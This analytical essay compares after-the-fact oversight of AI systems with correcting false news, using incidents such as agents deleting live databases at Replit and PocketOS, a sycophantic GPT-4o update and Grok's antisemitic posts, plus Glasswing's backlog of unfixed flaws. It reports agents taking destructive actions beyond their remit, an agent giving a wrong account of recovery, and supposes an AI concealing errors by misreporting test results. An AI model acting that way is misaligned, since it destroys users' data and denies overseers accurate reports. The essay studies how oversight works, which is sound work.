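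Other users have not recovered everything. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports a case from July 2026 in which an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that Anthropic's agent Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. At a steady rate, stopping it after a full minute would have saved only about 20,000 of them.

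Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera is a security company that sells protection against such damage, and the count is hard to interpret without knowing how many agents were running. People are also much more likely to publicise a deleted database than an error found and reversed in a minute, so famous incidents make after-the-fact oversight look worse than it usually is.

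### The timings compared

| Case | Fault began | Noticed | Stopped | Harm by then | What people could undo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | 9:30 on 1 August, with warnings from 8:01 | Around 9:30, but not understood | About 10:15 | Over 4 million unwanted trades | Knight could sell the positions, but lost over $460 million |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | 24 April | By 27 April | Mostly late on 27 April; fully about 29 April | Bad answers to a very large number of people | The update, but not what people did on its advice |
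| Grok, 2025 | About 11 p.m. on 7 July, perhaps earlier | During 8 July | About 3 p.m. on 8 July | Antisemitic public posts | The update and the posts, but not their effect on readers |
| Replit, 2025 | By 18 July | By 18 July | Ended by itself | Live database deleted | The deletion |
| PocketOS, 2026 | Afternoon of 24 April | Within 10 minutes | Ended by itself after 9 seconds | Live database and its backups deleted | The deletion, after about two days, but not the disruption |

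Faster detection would have helped much more in some of these cases than in others. At Knight, OpenAI and xAI, harm built up for as long as the fault continued, so finding it in half the time could have prevented much of the damage. The two deletions were complete before anyone could have reacted, so the outcome depended on how much people could recover.

Recovery went better than the victims first feared in both the Replit and PocketOS cases, but it depended on backups or recovery functions they had not known they could use. Antipov's example shows what can happen when backups are incomplete. A company that relies on reviewing an agent's actions afterwards should therefore practise restoring its data before it needs to, ideally from a copy the agent cannot reach.

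Knight also shows that noticing a fault is not enough to stop it. Its staff saw the symptom at once but did not know which part of the system was responsible. It's usually better then to shut down the whole system before looking for the cause, provided that a shutdown does little harm, which might not be true of a hospital or a power grid.

### More flaws found than fixed

Once AI makes errors easy to find, repairing them can become the bottleneck. The best public figures on this come from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic uses its models to look for security flaws in other people's software. The flaws are in ordinary programs and aren't mistakes by AI agents, but somebody still has to repair each one.

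Anthropic reports flaws in open-source software to the maintainers, who look after each program and are often volunteers, and keeps a public ledger of these reports. As of 2 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers but that were not marked as fixed. The remaining entries were duplicates, withdrawn or not yet reported, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

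Anthropic (2026) gives a higher figure on its own dashboard, 629 flaws patched out of 5,087 reported. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two counts and found that the 217 are the ones among the 629 marked "fixed" in the ledger. Anthropic's total includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to its report. It is therefore the better estimate of how many flaws maintainers have repaired, but it is still only 12% of those reported.

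The backlog has grown even though the share of flaws with a patch has risen. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that by 22 May 2026 Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, or 6%. Over the next 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 more flaws a day, while maintainers patched about three. The number of reported flaws without a patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. At three patches a day, clearing that backlog would take roughly four years, even if Anthropic reported nothing new.

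This projection is probably too gloomy, because many of the reports do not need a fix. Outside security firms had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without that check. The reports on curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were much less accurate. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) notes that curl's maintainers judged 19 of the 34 published reports not to be security flaws and six to be minor, with nine still to assess. One project can't establish the error rate for all the others, but every false report takes time a maintainer could have spent on a real flaw.

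VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that it could trace to Anthropic. Most of the unrepaired flaws have therefore probably not hurt anyone so far. (VulnCheck sells data on security flaws, as Cornelißen points out, which may explain the harsh tone of its report but does not make its counts wrong.)

A patch doesn't protect users until they install it, and Anthropic warns that its count of patches doesn't measure how many users have installed them. After a flaw is found, someone has to confirm it, report it, write a fix and get users to install it. AI has made finding flaws much faster, but Anthropic says that human review limits how many it can report, and the maintainers are even further behind. Oversight of AI agents after the fact could have the same problem. If an AI reviewer finds 1,000 wrong entries that an agent made in a company's accounts,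 someone still has to correct them and tell everybody who relied on them.

### What reporting deadlines are for

Laws that require companies to report AI incidents allow much more time than most of these incidents lasted. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. The European Union's AI Act generally gives companies 15 days after they become aware of a serious incident involving a high-risk AI system, but only ten days if somebody has died and two days if critical infrastructure has been seriously disrupted.

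Knight's faulty trading lasted 45 minutes, far less than a 72-hour reporting limit. The GPT-4o episode was the longest in the table, and OpenAI ended it after about five days. If a 72-hour limit had started on the Sunday when the problem became clear, a report would have been due on Wednesday, the day after OpenAI finished restoring the older model. None of the AI incidents in the table would clearly have required a report under these laws, because the American laws mainly concern deaths, serious injuries and catastrophic risks, and the European reporting periods apply to systems in sensitive uses such as medical care or hiring.

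The deadlines are still useful, because their main purpose is to let regulators and other companies learn from an incident and to hold the responsible company to account, not to stop harm already under way. An investigator needs time to find out what happened. A company that had to publish an explanation within an hour would often get it wrong, and the staff writing it could not be working on the fault. The SEC's order on Knight came more than 14 months after the event and is still one of the clearest accounts of how an automated system can fail.

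But companies learn from incidents only if they look beyond the exact error. In October 2011, ten months before its disaster, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when its system traded on test data that staff had forgotten to remove. Knight fixed that problem, but the SEC criticised it for not asking whether its other systems could send faulty orders.

The Replit and PocketOS deletions suggest that companies may not learn from each other's failures. After Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's database, Replit began separating test databases from live ones automatically, improved its recovery functions and promised a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. The case was widely publicized, but nine months later an agent working on a test task at PocketOS could still delete live data. An official report with specific recommendations might have influenced other companies more than news stories did,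 though this is hard to know.

Reports can also limit harm when the same fault exists elsewhere. If a popular agent has a flaw that leads it to delete live databases, a warning from the first victim could protect thousands of others, so a 72-hour deadline would be considerably better than a 15-day one. An immediate short notice, followed by a full report, would warn other companies without rushing the investigation. California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger does something similar for the most serious cases.

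### Where late detection resembles late correction

AI errors and false news can both cause damage before anyone knows something is wrong. United Airlines' shares reached their lowest price seven minutes after the false bankruptcy report appeared on traders' terminals, and PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. United's denial and Crane's call for help came quickly, but too late to prevent most of the immediate loss.

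People also tend to check material more slowly than AI produces it. Community Notes wait hours for human ratings even when an AI program has written them in minutes. By November 2026, outside firms had reviewed only 17% of the 37,966 possible flaws that Anthropic's models had found. Adding AI reviewers could help, but they may share the blind spots of the systems they check. OpenAI's user trial had a similar problem, with the same bias towards agreeable answers as the training.

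False alarms also cause problems in both cases. X's rating system keeps some unnecessary notes off harmless posts but delays useful notes. OpenAI could have held back its update because a few testers were uneasy, but doing so every time would also delay many good updates. Too many alarms can make people stop reading them. According to Cornelißen, the curl project has accepted reports of minor and medium flaws only as public posts since October 2026, because of an "avalanche" of reports.

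A correct warning can go unseen, as most fact-checks do. Knight's 97 emails were accurate and early, so sending them sooner would not have helped much. Staff needed the warning somewhere they were already looking.

### Where an operator has the advantage

The main advantage of overseeing an AI system is that its operator can usually turn it off. xAI disabled Grok on X, and OpenAI replaced the faulty version of GPT-4o with an older one for all users in about a day. Nobody can turn off a rumour, because copies of it remain and people remember it. Even a trading halt only temporarily stops people from trading on it.

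An operator can use this advantage only if it controls the system's actions and notices the problem while harm is still building up. Turning off an agent does not restore the files it has deleted. Staff may also hesitate to switch a system off when doing so is expensive. A rule agreed in advance, such as an automatic stop when losses pass a fixed amount, removes that hesitation. Knight had such a control for some of its trading strategies, but not for the system that failed.

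Operators also tend to have far better records than fact-checkers. Crane could publish the exact command that deleted his database, but nobody could list everyone who heard the rumour about a bomber on the Baghdad bridge. A company that keeps complete logs can identify and write to every customer who received a wrong answer, so its correction can reach nearly everyone affected, which fact-checkers almost never achieve. In practice, companies often issue only a public statement.

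Staff may not be able to find the cause of a failure quickly even when they have logs. Knight's unwanted shares collected in an account that also held positions from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the shares were coming from. An agent's own explanation is weaker evidence than its logs. After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had acted as it did, and it wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. A language model can produce a plausible explanation like this after the event whether or not it describes the real cause. The Replit agent's statement about recovery was wrong, which is a good reason to check what agents write against independent records.

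Developers can also retrain a model or return it to an earlier version, and the change applies to every user. When OpenAI restored the older GPT-4o, users received a model with none of the faulty version's tendencies. People are harder to correct, and some still rely on a video they know is a deepfake.

But retraining can introduce new faults. OpenAI produced the sycophantic version of GPT-4o by retraining the model to improve it. The company's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem in combination. A developer who retrains a model to remove one error therefore has to test for others, and returning to a version with known behaviour is usually the safer first step.

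### Where AI errors are harder to contain

AI systems can act much faster than a crowd. An agent with the right access can cause the whole loss with one command, while even a false headline that moves share prices in seconds usually needs people or trading programs to receive it and respond. Abdelwahab also argues that agents tend to continue after a mistake, sometimes making things worse as they try to repair it, whereas a person would stop and ask for help. Agents may well have this tendency, but people can do the same, as Knight's engineers did when they tried to fix their system and made things worse by removing the working code.

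A model can repeat one error in a huge number of places. People who hear a rumour judge it separately, and some will check it or warn others, but copies of a faulty model share the same fault and may all fail in similar situations. A repeated error is easier to detect than a single one, however. If one answer in 10,000 is dangerous and a service gives a million answers a day, it will give about 100 dangerous answers a day. The first complaint may then come within hours, though by then many more people could have received similar answers.

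Errors by AI can also remain hidden for longer than false news. A false story has to reach an audience to do harm, so it will probably reach someone who knows better. If an agent changes the wrong figures in a database, the owner may not notice until months later, when other people's work already depends on them. An AI system might also conceal an error, for example by reporting that a failed test had passed. None of the incidents in the table involved clear concealment. They all caused obvious damage or public complaints, which is partly why so much is known about them, so they were likely detected sooner than less visible errors would be.

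A developer cannot roll back a model once it has published the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, because anyone can copy them and run the model on their own computers. If the developer later finds a dangerous fault, it can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but it cannot delete their copies, see how they use them or find out who has them. People can still use open models safely, and the owner of each copy can turn it off. But the developer, much like a fact-checker, depends on other people seeing the correction and choosing to act on it.
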